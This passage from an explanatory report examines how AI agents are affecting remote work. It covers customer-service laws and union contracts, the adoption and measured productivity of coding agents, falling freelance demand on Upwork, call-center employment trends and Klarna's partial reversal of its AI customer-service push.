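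Call centers are a better guide to office work, and their contracts are weaker on AI. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) won a joint committee at AT&T to discuss AI's effects on members. CWA's 2026 agreement with Verizon runs to August 2030, and *2026 Contract Extension Between CWA and Verizon* (CWA District 1, 2026) lists no AI clause. The agreement does require Verizon to hire at least 280 call center employees in New York and New England, and it raises the share of technical support calls guaranteed to members from 70 to 73 percent by 2028. This guarantee protects members from losing calls to contractors, but if it counts only calls that reach a person, software agents could still reduce the number of calls members handle.

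Notice clauses can be stronger than they look. CWA's *It's in Your Contract* counts 58 newsroom contracts with language on AI and describes an arbitration case that Politico journalists won after management introduced AI tools without following the agreed safeguards. For most employers, though, a duty to notify and talk delays a project by weeks or months but doesn't prevent it.

### Laws that require a human option

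The CWA also sponsored California's AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Businesses with more than $500 million in revenue will have 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or arrange a callback, or face a fine of up to $5,000 per violation (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). According to Faisal's *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (2026), the law also forbids covered businesses to present a chatbot as human and applies to companies based outside California that serve customers there.

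Business groups led by CalChamber (2026) argued that the bill would raise costs and might make service worse. The law's effect on staffing will depend on how often customers ask for a person. If a company gets 10,000 inquiries a day and 20% of customers ask for a person, it needs staff for 2,000 inquiries. If better software reduces that share to 2%, it needs staff for 200, plus some spare capacity for busy hours. The law therefore slows the replacement of staff most where software agents do the job badly. It also doesn't reserve the work for union members or even for employees, since the bill as amended in April counted a contractor as a human agent (California Assembly, *Assembly Third Reading AB 1609 (Zbur)*, 2026).

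PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building transfers to a person into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. With these transfers, a company can comply with the law and still have a software agent answer every call first.

Other laws concern decisions more than conversations. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes a Colorado law taking effect in January that lets people request human review when an algorithm makes an important decision against them. The reviewer must be trained and able to overturn the decision. From 2027, Georgia will require a person to approve an insurer's refusal to authorize medical care. Europeans have had a right to human intervention in some automated decisions since 2018, and *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*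 (Wilson) reports that new EU rules will let shoppers talk to a human instead of a chatbot. The Colorado law applies only after a decision goes against someone, so an agent can still approve thousands of routine applications without review.

These laws don't affect most work that can be done remotely, because customers never see it. About three million Americans work in call centers (CBS News, 2025), which is roughly 2 percent of US employment, or 5 percent of the jobs that could be done remotely by Dingel and Neiman's estimate. Many other office workers also deal with the public, but customers don't ask whether a person reconciled a shop's bank statement.

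### Why customers ask for a person

CBS News also reports that about 70 percent of Americans find automated phone systems more frustrating than human representatives. This doesn't show that they would object to a good AI agent, because many have mainly dealt with bad menus. Elliott tells of a PayPal customer who lost $125 to hackers and contacted an automated assistant. It offered to connect her with a person, but when she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer, four times in all. She wanted a person because the machine couldn't help her. An agent that could investigate and return the money might have satisfied her.

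*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) separated dislike of AI from dislike of poor service by keeping the service the same and changing only what customers knew about it. In this field experiment, more than 6,200 customers of a financial company got a sales call from either a trained employee or a chatbot with a human-sounding voice. The chatbot sold as much as skilled employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones, as long as customers didn't know it was a chatbot. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80 percent.

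The service was the same, so the fall came from telling customers they were talking to a chatbot. Once they knew, they judged it less knowledgeable and less caring, but a belief about competence can change with experience. The fall was smaller for customers who had used AI before. People may also be more patient with an AI that solves a problem they have than with an unwanted sales call, which is easy to end.

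*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a newer experiment with contrasting results. It covered 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some were interviewed by a human recruiter, some by an AI voice agent, and some could choose. Of those with a choice, 78 percent chose the AI. Job applicants aren't customers, and some may have picked the AI because it was available immediately or seemed less intimidating. Still, most applicants with a choice were willing to talk to a machine about something important to them.

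People may feel differently about an entire occupation than about a single call. Friis and Riley (2026), in *Performance or Principle*, collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from US adults to find out whether people object to AI because it performs poorly or on principle. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of occupations with AI as it was, and 58 percent if AI did the work better and more cheaply, according to Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026). They found it morally wrong to automate about 12 percent of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, however well AI performed.

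These results suggest a lasting preference for people, but one that protects little of the work that can be done remotely. Most caregiving takes place in person, although therapists and some clergy can work by video. The ratings are opinions about what society should allow, and people don't always follow such opinions when they choose a service. Someone who wants therapists to be human may still talk to a chatbot late at night, when no therapist is available.

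### Ways around the resistance

A startup that begins with agents has no staff who could withhold knowledge and no union contract. Tawil reports a concern that competition from such firms could speed up layoffs elsewhere. An established retailer can spend three years winning over its returns department only if no competitor undercuts it in the meantime. The startup would still have to win customers and obey disclosure laws, so it avoids resistance from workers more easily than from the public.

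Work can also move abroad. If a US company buys its bookkeeping from a foreign firm that uses agents, its American staff have little chance to obstruct the agents, and no customer talks to the bookkeeper. Some legislators want to restrict such moves for call centers. congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* describes a Senate bill that would require 120 days' notice before a company moves call center work overseas and give customers the right to an immediate transfer to a person in the US. The bill wouldn't affect bookkeeping or other work that customers don't see.

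Employers can replace people with agents without layoffs, by not replacing workers who leave. When Verizon bought Frontier Communications, some Frontier workers got three years of protection from layoffs, CWA District 1 (2026) reports. But an employer that loses a fifth of its staff each year and replaces nobody would shed about half its jobs in three years. Verizon's promise to hire 280 people is a better defense against this than a ban on layoffs because it commits the company to filling positions, which few contracts or laws do. A hiring freeze also provokes less resistance than layoffs, because the people who lose most are applicants who never get an interview. Tawil notes that fields such as law might keep their senior professionals and hire fewer juniors each year.

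Lower prices could overcome much of the remaining reluctance. A customer who would pay up to $50 extra for a human accountant will choose one at $200 over an AI service at $170, but not over an AI service at $20. Tawil points out that top lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, so the price gap could be much larger in law. A client with a serious case may still pay that rate, because losing could cost far more. The same client might readily use an agent to check a lease, and someone who could never afford a lawyer would be choosing between the agent and no help at all.

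## Coding agents as the fastest case so far

Programmers have adopted agents more readily than most other workers. When METR (2026) began a new experiment on developers' productivity in August 2025, it had trouble recruiting because a growing share of developers didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. By the following summer, most professional developers were using coding agents every week.

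### From suggestions to whole projects

In 2021 GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, previewed Copilot, a tool that suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. From late 2022, chatbots could write longer pieces of code, but people still had to copy it into their own files and test it. In February 2025 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that can read a project's files, edit them and run the program. The public version followed in May. A year later, such agents could work for hours and hand parts of a job to other agents.

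Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade at the company that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, while a person would normally need two or three days. An autocomplete tool could have helped only after the engineer had found the fault.

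### How many developers use agents

The software toolmaker JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90 percent used agents at work at least weekly and 68 percent used them daily. A year earlier, about 31 percent of developers in a survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow used agents at least monthly, according to Tech Brew (2025).

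Stack Overflow (2026) found less daily use than JetBrains did. In April, 37 percent of its respondents used agents at work every day, up from 14 percent in 2025. Its sample included students and academics, but the figure for developers alone was only 40 percent. JetBrains asked a little later, in a year when use was rising fast, and may have counted more products as agents.

Even the lower figures imply unusually fast adoption. On a logistic curve, a rise from 14 to 37 percent in about ten months gives a growth rate k of about 1.5, so going from 10 to 90 percent would take around three years. The same calculation gave about nine years for AI among US firms and 30 for cloud computing in the EU. The difference is partly because those figures cover firms of every kind, while all developers work on computers.

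Developers also switch products quickly. The share of developers using Claude Code rose from 18 percent in January 2026 to 39 percent by mid-year, and the share using OpenAI's Codex rose from 3 to 16 percent. Copilot, once the market leader, fell from 29 to 21 percent in a year. Microsoft owns both GitHub and the most popular code editor, but bundling didn't protect Copilot as it had protected Teams. A competing agent can work on the same files, and a developer can try one in minutes.

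### How much code agents write

Programmers save their changes in batches called *commits*. They open a *pull request* to add changes to a shared project, and a colleague usually reviews it before merging the code. The figures below come from Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), Anthropic, EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) and Askayo's *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026).

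| What is counted | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated share of Google's new code | 25% (2024) | 75% (April 2026) | Semafor |
| Claude's share of code merged at Anthropic | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic |
| GitHub pull requests that an agent drafted | 17% (March 2026) | Over 40% (September 2026) | EconoTimes |
| Claude Code's share of public commits on GitHub | 0.7% (September 2025) | 4.5% (March 2026) | AI Focus |
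| AI-written share of web developers' code, by their own estimate | 28% (2025) | 56% (2026) | Askayo |

Some engineers report even higher figures. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said he had submitted 22 pull requests in one day, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026).

Google and Anthropic sell the tools they are describing, and typical companies are probably well behind them. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, put the share of code written by AI at 27.4 percent in early 2026, about half of what web developers estimated. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* notes that people who already use AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it.

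The GitHub figure is also higher than an outside count. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* found an agent's mark on 21 percent of a sample of public pull requests up to the end of October. That count is probably too low, because agents don't always leave a mark and it leaves out private projects, which GitHub can see. Early in the year, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Claude Code would write more than 20 percent of public commits by the end of 2026. By October 31, Claude's mark was on 19.8 percent of public pull requests. Pull requests are a different measure from commits, but the figure suggests the forecast wasn't far off.

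The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much more a programmer gets done. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert one into the other, and that the share depends on whether it includes scripts that are run once and thrown away. An engineer who lets an agent write hundreds of these scripts could reach 90 percent with little increase in useful output.

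GitHub's numbers suggest that agents have so far added to the code people write more than they have replaced it. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Together with the percentages, this implies the number of other pull requests also rose, from roughly 90 million to as many as 165 million. Some of those must also contain AI-written code, so people may not have typed more code than before.

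Anthropic said Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, more than double the rate at the start of the year. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates that Claude Code's rivals Cursor and Codex were at $2 billion and $1 billion around that time. The total of $5.5 billion comes to about $180 a year for each of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, a tiny fraction of their pay. Spending has probably grown a lot since. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's annualized revenue at $80 billion at the end of October, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, but that includes all of its products.

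### Why software went first

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a button that should export a report but does nothing. Everything the agent needs to read or change is text, which language models handle best, and developers have trained these models on huge amounts of public code. The project probably has automated tests, so the agent can make a change, run the tests and try again if they fail. Version control keeps earlier versions of the code, so the programmer can undo a bad change with one command.

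Coding agents take little work to integrate because they run on the programmer's own machine, where the files and tools already are. The engineers who build them also use them all day, so they notice faults at once and don't have to ask a customer what went wrong.

Other office jobs have some of these advantages:

| Advantage | Accounting | Legal review | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The material is text | Mostly | Yes | Partly, with images and video |
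| A computer can check the result | Partly, since accounts have to balance | Hardly at all | Partly, through sales and clicks |
| Mistakes are easy to undo | Until the firm pays or files | Until someone signs or relies on the advice | Until publication |
| The tools are ready for agents | Depends on the accounting program | Mostly | Mostly |
| The builders do this work themselves | No | No | No |

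The automatic check is probably the most important advantage. Users can see whether a piece of work is right, and an AI company can train a model on millions of attempts without paying a person to grade them. Being text-based isn't enough, since legal work is text too, but Anthropic found Claude covering a much smaller share of it than of computing work.

Of the three jobs, accounting comes closest to programming. A script can confirm that payments match invoices, but accounts can balance even when an expense is charged to the wrong project. Marketers can show two versions of an advertisement to small audiences and compare sales, though the result may take a week and depend partly on luck. In legal review, a missing clause may not matter until a dispute years later, so neither the client nor the AI company quickly learns that the agent made a mistake.

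### Whether agents make developers faster

The best-known experiment found instead that AI slowed developers down. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), yet the developers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, as Dubach recounts.

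The slowdown finding is out of date because it describes the tools of early 2025. But the developers' own estimates were wrong, which is still a reason to be wary of surveys.

METR's later experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first experiment finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The newcomers took 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result rules out zero effect, but METR thinks both probably underestimate the time saved, because the keenest AI users didn't take part and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

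*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers kept those tasks out of the experiment, the true gain was larger than METR measured. METR's February progress report (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially.

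Developers' own estimates are far higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could review the published work of only two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

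Anthropic also reports large productivity gains. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, a figure Anthropic considers somewhat too high. By the second quarter, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

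An 18 percent saving in time means about 22 percent more work per hour, far less than three or four times as much. Models improved between the experiment and the surveys, but probably not by enough to close the gap. Agents seem to have been making most developers faster by 2026, but by much less than the developers believed. The agents of December 2026 are more capable still, and nobody has tested them in a trial like METR's.

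### What slows software down now

Writing code takes up only 25 to 35 percent of the work of producing software, according to Dubach (2026). People also have to find out what users need, design the program, review and test the code, and release it. If coding takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, total output is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by the share of time that part takes. If coding takes 30 percent of the time and becomes eight times faster, output rises by only 36 percent. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 43 percent. To quadruple output, as Anthropic's researchers believe they have, AI has to speed up at least three-quarters of the job. That is possible at a company where agents also run experiments and track down faults, but a firm that uses them only to write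 code should expect a much smaller gain.

Review is the most obvious bottleneck, because an agent can produce changes faster than anyone can read them. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before it is merged. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That helps, since good engineers had missed all of those bugs, but most would still have got through. Dubach reports that Google's DORA research program, which studies how companies deliver software, links AI use to both more frequent releases and more instability. Stack Overflow describes workplace agents as still mostly monitored.

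Coding agents speed up building software, but they don't make deciding what to build much faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to make an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't that important to the project, so the researcher's speed rises more than the value of the work. Jay Parikh, a Microsoft executive, told a GitHub conference, "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters."

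Some neglected jobs turn out to be worth doing. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years, so without an agent the company would presumably have lived with the errors.

### Jobs for young developers

Employment of the youngest US developers began falling well before agents existed. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in records from the payroll company ADP that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers did much better. Employment of young workers also fell in customer service and other jobs exposed to AI, so the economists suspect that AI is part of the cause.

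AI may affect juniors first because agents are best at tasks that someone else has specified. Anthropic says its new employees start with such tasks, such as fixing an export button, while its most senior employees decide what the team should build next quarter.

But several other things happened at about the same time. Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, which made investors less willing to fund growth, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. From 2022, US tax law made firms spread the deduction for software development over several years, until Congress reversed this for domestic work in 2025. Lambert and Schindler's results suggest that the shift to remote work may also have discouraged firms from hiring juniors. When a firm stops hiring for any reason, the number of young employees falls first, so the age pattern alone isn't enough to show that AI was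 the cause.

The timing also suggests that agents weren't the original cause. Claude Code didn't exist until 2025, and only 14 percent of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey used agents daily that year. Chatbots and autocomplete could have contributed earlier, though they seem too weak to explain a large drop in 2023. The payroll data end too soon to show what happened once most developers had agents. Hartley and colleagues found no clear effect on job postings and layoffs, but an average over many occupations could hide a change in one.

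Agents could even make junior engineers a better bargain. DX reports that juniors use AI the most and that those who use it daily now save as much time as their seniors. A firm might prefer two juniors to one expensive senior if agents supply the coding skill that beginners lack. But if the scarce skill is spotting agents' mistakes, the firm would prefer the senior and would then have to work out where its future reviewers will come from.

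### First of many, or an exception

Once coding agents could do useful work, developers adopted them in about a year, and their employers didn't have to buy equipment or reorganize departments. This is good evidence for fast diffusion. But programmers used agents as tools and kept their jobs, much as office workers kept theirs when they moved home in 2020. Even in programming, where conditions were best, firms didn't use agents as unsupervised workers.

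Better models alone are unlikely to bring other work up to this pace, because most of it lacks a quick automatic check. But agents that write code can supply some of those checks. An accounting agent can write a script that compares every invoice with the order behind it, and an analyst's agent can rerun a calculation in two different ways. Sacra notes that Anthropic has reused Claude Code's way of working for Excel and PowerPoint. In Epoch's July survey, data analysis was already the task US workers most often gave to AI instead of a colleague. Bookkeeping, data cleaning and routine reports therefore look like the next candidates. A script can't test whether a contract will hold up in court or whether customers will still like a brand next year, so lawyers and marketers will probably keep checking agents' work by hand for longer.

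## What has happened to freelance work and call centers

If AI can be hired like a remote worker, it should affect freelancers and call centers early. Their work is already remote, and businesses buy much of it by the project or through contracts with outside suppliers. A client who prefers an agent can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone or reorganizing a department. Freelancers often start with little more than a written brief, so an agent's lack of inside knowledge matters less. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said customer support would be "totally gone". By late 2026 demand for people had fallen in parts of both markets, but it was nowhere near gone.

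### Fewer contracts for exposed freelancers

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang gave each freelancer's line of work an exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues, counting only tasks that a language model could speed up without extra software. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. They compared how demand changed in more and less exposed work after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

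Demand in the most exposed category fell by about 7 percent relative to an unexposed one. In the year to March 2026 the gap was 9.6 percent, so the effect was still growing more than three years after the release.

The loss of contracts was probably somewhat larger than these percentages, because Siddiq and Zhang added one to every quarterly count before taking logarithms. They did this because more than half of the counts were zero. For a freelancer who would otherwise win two contracts a quarter, which is close to the average, a 7 percent fall on this measure means losing about 10 percent of contracts. But most freelancers don't work in translation. At the average exposure score of 0.25, the estimated fall is only about 2 percent.

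The choice of freelancers could bias the result in either direction. Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles in March 2026, so they missed people who had closed their accounts, possibly including some of those who lost the most work. They also included only freelancers who had won a contract in 2022. If newcomers have since taken a growing share of the exposed work, the study's figures overstate the fall in clients' total demand.

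### Skills count for less and price for more

Siddiq and Zhang also examined which qualities clients seemed to look for in freelancers. For each quarter, they used four kinds of information to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win: the freelancer's self-description, education and past jobs, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. They fitted the model with every combination of the four and averaged how much each one changed the prediction.

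After ChatGPT's release, the three kinds of information about skill together became 7.8 percent less important in the most exposed work, and price became 1.1 percent more important. Part of the decline for skill is arithmetic, because the four contributions add up to predicted demand and some of them had to shrink when demand did. The increase for price is more informative because it happened while demand fell.

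One explanation is that AI improves weak freelancers' work more than strong ones', so clients see them as interchangeable and pick the cheaper one. Two other results fit this explanation. Strong-profile freelancers' lead over others shrank most in exposed work, by an extra 10 percent in the last year of data. Demand also moved toward cheaper freelancers, though this was statistically clear only in that year. Earlier research summarized in *From Producing to Validating* (2026) found that experienced, top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations did no better than the rest, and perhaps worse. Siddiq and Zhang couldn't follow individual clients, so they would have seen the same figures if the clients who cared most about quality had left Upwork or those who cared most about price had joined.

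A freelancer can therefore lose work to AI without any client using an agent. A cheaper competitor with a chatbot is enough.

### What clients still ask people to do

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares Upwork job posts with a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations. Three of the six researchers work for OpenAI, which sells the AI, and three work for Upwork, which earns its money when clients hire freelancers. Both companies therefore have reason to welcome evidence that clients need AI and freelancers together.

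The table shows some of the kinds of work they compared. The last column shows the relative change in each kind's share of posts from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

| Kind of work | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, early 2026 | Change in share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile app development | 0.2% | 7.8% | +41% |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | +16% |
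| Customer service and tech support | 6.5% | 1.2% | +10% |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | 0.9% | 3.8% | −4% |
| Data entry and transcription | 0.4% | 1.1% | −22% |
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | −31% |

Content writing, such as blog posts and product descriptions, lost almost a third of its share in one year. People use ChatGPT more for this work than for anything else in the table, so many clients are probably writing their own drafts with it. Video and animation gained share, which fits agents' poor results on visual projects in the Remote Labor Index.

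Of the 63 kinds of work that Chin and colleagues matched, only 43 fit the pattern of losing share if they were common in ChatGPT and gaining it if they were uncommon. Customer service was an exception, gaining share on Upwork although people often use ChatGPT for it. Web development lost two percentage points while mobile development gained more than two, although coding agents can do both. Data entry shrank despite being uncommon in ChatGPT, perhaps because clients automated it with other software, which a sample of ChatGPT conversations would miss.

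When the whole market is shrinking, a kind of work can also gain share while its number of jobs stays flat or falls. Total posts fell between early 2023 and early 2025, and posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast.

Chin and colleagues also looked at posts that ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving an AI's output. Fixed budgets for these projects were 52 percent higher than for others in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days.

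Some of these posts combine AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics, or a chatbot with the work of connecting it to an app. This looks like the partial automation that Gans and Goldfarb describe, in which a machine does some tasks and people do the rest. But the comparison doesn't show that AI made the projects bigger, because clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

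### Call centers after a decade of growth

Global call center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Revelio, a workforce data company, has 70 quarterly readings since 2009. Employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

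The decline in call-center employment began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-center employment used to grow in step with other office and administrative work, but after ChatGPT's release it stalled or fell while the other work kept growing. Measured against that growth, the shortfall in call-center jobs in these countries is larger than the fall in headcount.

Of the workers who leave call centers in the middle-income countries for other jobs, only 10.8 percent move up to technical support, customer success (helping business customers get more from a product), or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

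Call-center employment is still growing in the Philippines, one of the biggest suppliers of such work. Contact centers and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of almost 4 percent, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry once aimed for 2.5 million workers in outsourcing as a whole by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million.

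The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict. The Philippine total includes back-office work as well as calls, and it stops at the end of 2025, while the steepest fall in Revelio's data came later. Companies in rich countries may also be sending more of their remaining calls to the Philippines. AI could even encourage this. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labor is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. An early AI translation feature on eBay, for example, raised international exports by 17.5 percent.

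Total employment can also grow while young workers lose jobs, as they have in US customer service. We can't tell whether this is happening in the Philippines because, as Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* points out, nobody has published Philippine figures by age.

Most employers are reducing their staff by not replacing some of the workers who leave. In a survey reported by the trade publication Outsource Accelerator, half of customer service leaders had paused hiring or planned to within 18 months. Employment has fallen about 2 percent a year since the peak, so if a fifth of workers leave each year, call centers are still filling roughly nine in ten vacancies.

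### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna replaced customer service workers with AI and then reversed that decision, but only partly. It is the best-known example of such a reversal.

Gizmodo reports that Klarna stopped hiring in 2023 and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said he wanted the company to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig". The following year Klarna introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's models. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, about two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees.

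Klarna's figure described an amount of work, not a number of dismissals, though some later accounts, such as one in Inquirer, reported it as the replacement of a 700-person department. Fortune (2024) reported that December that the company's staff had shrunk by 22 percent, to 3,500, mostly because people left. Klarna also used outside contact centers, so some of the people who lost work probably worked for other companies.

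In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the emphasis on AI had led to "lower quality", and Klarna began recruiting people again (Fortune, 2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. CXM's *Klarna rethinks AI push, rehires humans after automation stumbles* reports that the new recruits work remotely and log in when needed, an arrangement he compared to Uber. Klarna has looked for recruits among its own customers, who already know the product, and Siemiatkowski has described human help as a VIP service.

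Klarna kept using the assistant, which by early 2026 was doing the work of more than 850 employees, by the company's count. In November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced another assistant, which works through WhatsApp and iMessage and can find and buy products for customers. The company opened a waiting list for it on November 17. Klarna now uses AI for routine questions, keeps people for customers who want or need them, and is giving AI new kinds of work.

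The assistant was handling two-thirds of the chats within a month. Over the next two years, its workload, measured by how many employees would be needed to do the same work, grew by only about a fifth, even though AI models improved enormously. The first chats it took over were probably the easy ones. To handle 2.3 million conversations in a month, 700 people would each have to get through about 150 every working day, so many of the conversations must have been short.

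An assistant that handles two-thirds of the chats can save much less than two-thirds of employees' time, because the chats it handles may be the easy ones. If an easy chat takes an employee 4 minutes and a hard one takes 15, then out of 100 chats, the 67 easy ones take about four and a half hours and the 33 hard ones take more than eight. Handling all the easy chats would then save only about 35 percent of the employees' time.

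### Whether this is fast

Telephone operators are the closest historical comparison. "Answering the Call of Automation" (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) describes how AT&T replaced them with mechanical switches in just over half of the US telephone network between 1920 and 1940. When the switches reached a city, most operator jobs there disappeared. Ten years later, former operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or not working at all, much like many of the call-center workers in Revelio's data.

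AT&T's switches took 20 years to cover half the network, or about 2.5 percentage points a year. Call-center employment has been falling by about 2 percent a year, so AI has so far removed these jobs no faster than the switches spread, although it needs no new equipment in the call centers. At 2 percent a year, employment would take more than thirty years to halve.

Call-center employment started to decline unusually early, peaking only 13 months after ChatGPT came out. Cash machines had been around for decades before the number of bank tellers fell. James Bessen explains in "Toil and Technology" (2015) that the average city branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, but that banks opened 43 percent more city branches, which made up for most of the loss. The call-center decline has also been faster than the one the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected for US customer service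 employment, which was 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2025). Call centers worldwide lost that share in less than three years.

Content writing on Upwork is the clearest case of fast change. It lost almost a third of its share of demand in a year, and no earlier office technology in this comparison cut a job's share that quickly. But it is a small category of work, and clients could replace it with a chatbot they already had.

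### How much of it is AI

Offshoring can explain why call-center jobs disappeared in rich countries but not why the world total fell, since moving a job from Ohio to Manila doesn't change it. A weak economy isn't a good explanation either, because other office work kept growing in the middle-income countries. But customers have been moving from phone calls to websites and apps for years, regardless of AI, which may also explain some of the decline. In the UK, employment in the call-center industry fell by an average of 3.5 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, according to the market research firm IBISWorld, and almost half of that period was before ChatGPT's release.

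US job advertisements are another reason for caution. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that postings for jobs exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT's release and did not clearly fall faster afterward, according to Outsource Accelerator's *ChatGPT didn't trigger the hiring slowdown, NY Fed study Says*. Their study covers many occupations through January 2026, so it could miss an effect limited to call centers or one that began with this year's agents.

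Even the part of the decline that AI did cause could have come from AI making workers faster, without doing anyone's whole job. The Straits Times cites a study in which an AI assistant helped customer support workers resolve 15 percent more issues per hour. If all its workers gained that much, a call center could handle the same number of issues with 13 percent fewer people. That is more than twice the fall that Revelio found, so such a tool could account for the whole decline.

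The evidence that AI reduced demand is stronger for freelancing, because Siddiq and Zhang compared exposed work with unexposed work on the same site. A general slump in freelancing after the pandemic would have affected both kinds of work. Another cause that mainly hurt writers and translators could still explain part of the gap, but it would have had to start at about the same time as ChatGPT and keep growing for three years.

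Freelancing also helps answer Patel's question of whether AI spreads slowly because firms are slow or because it can't yet do the work. An Upwork client can try an agent and hire a person the next day if it fails, without having to connect old software or persuade staff. If firms' habits were the main obstacle, demand for freelancers whose work is exposed to AI should have collapsed. It fell by about a tenth, which suggests that AI couldn't yet do most of the work. However, Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, before agents' best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply.
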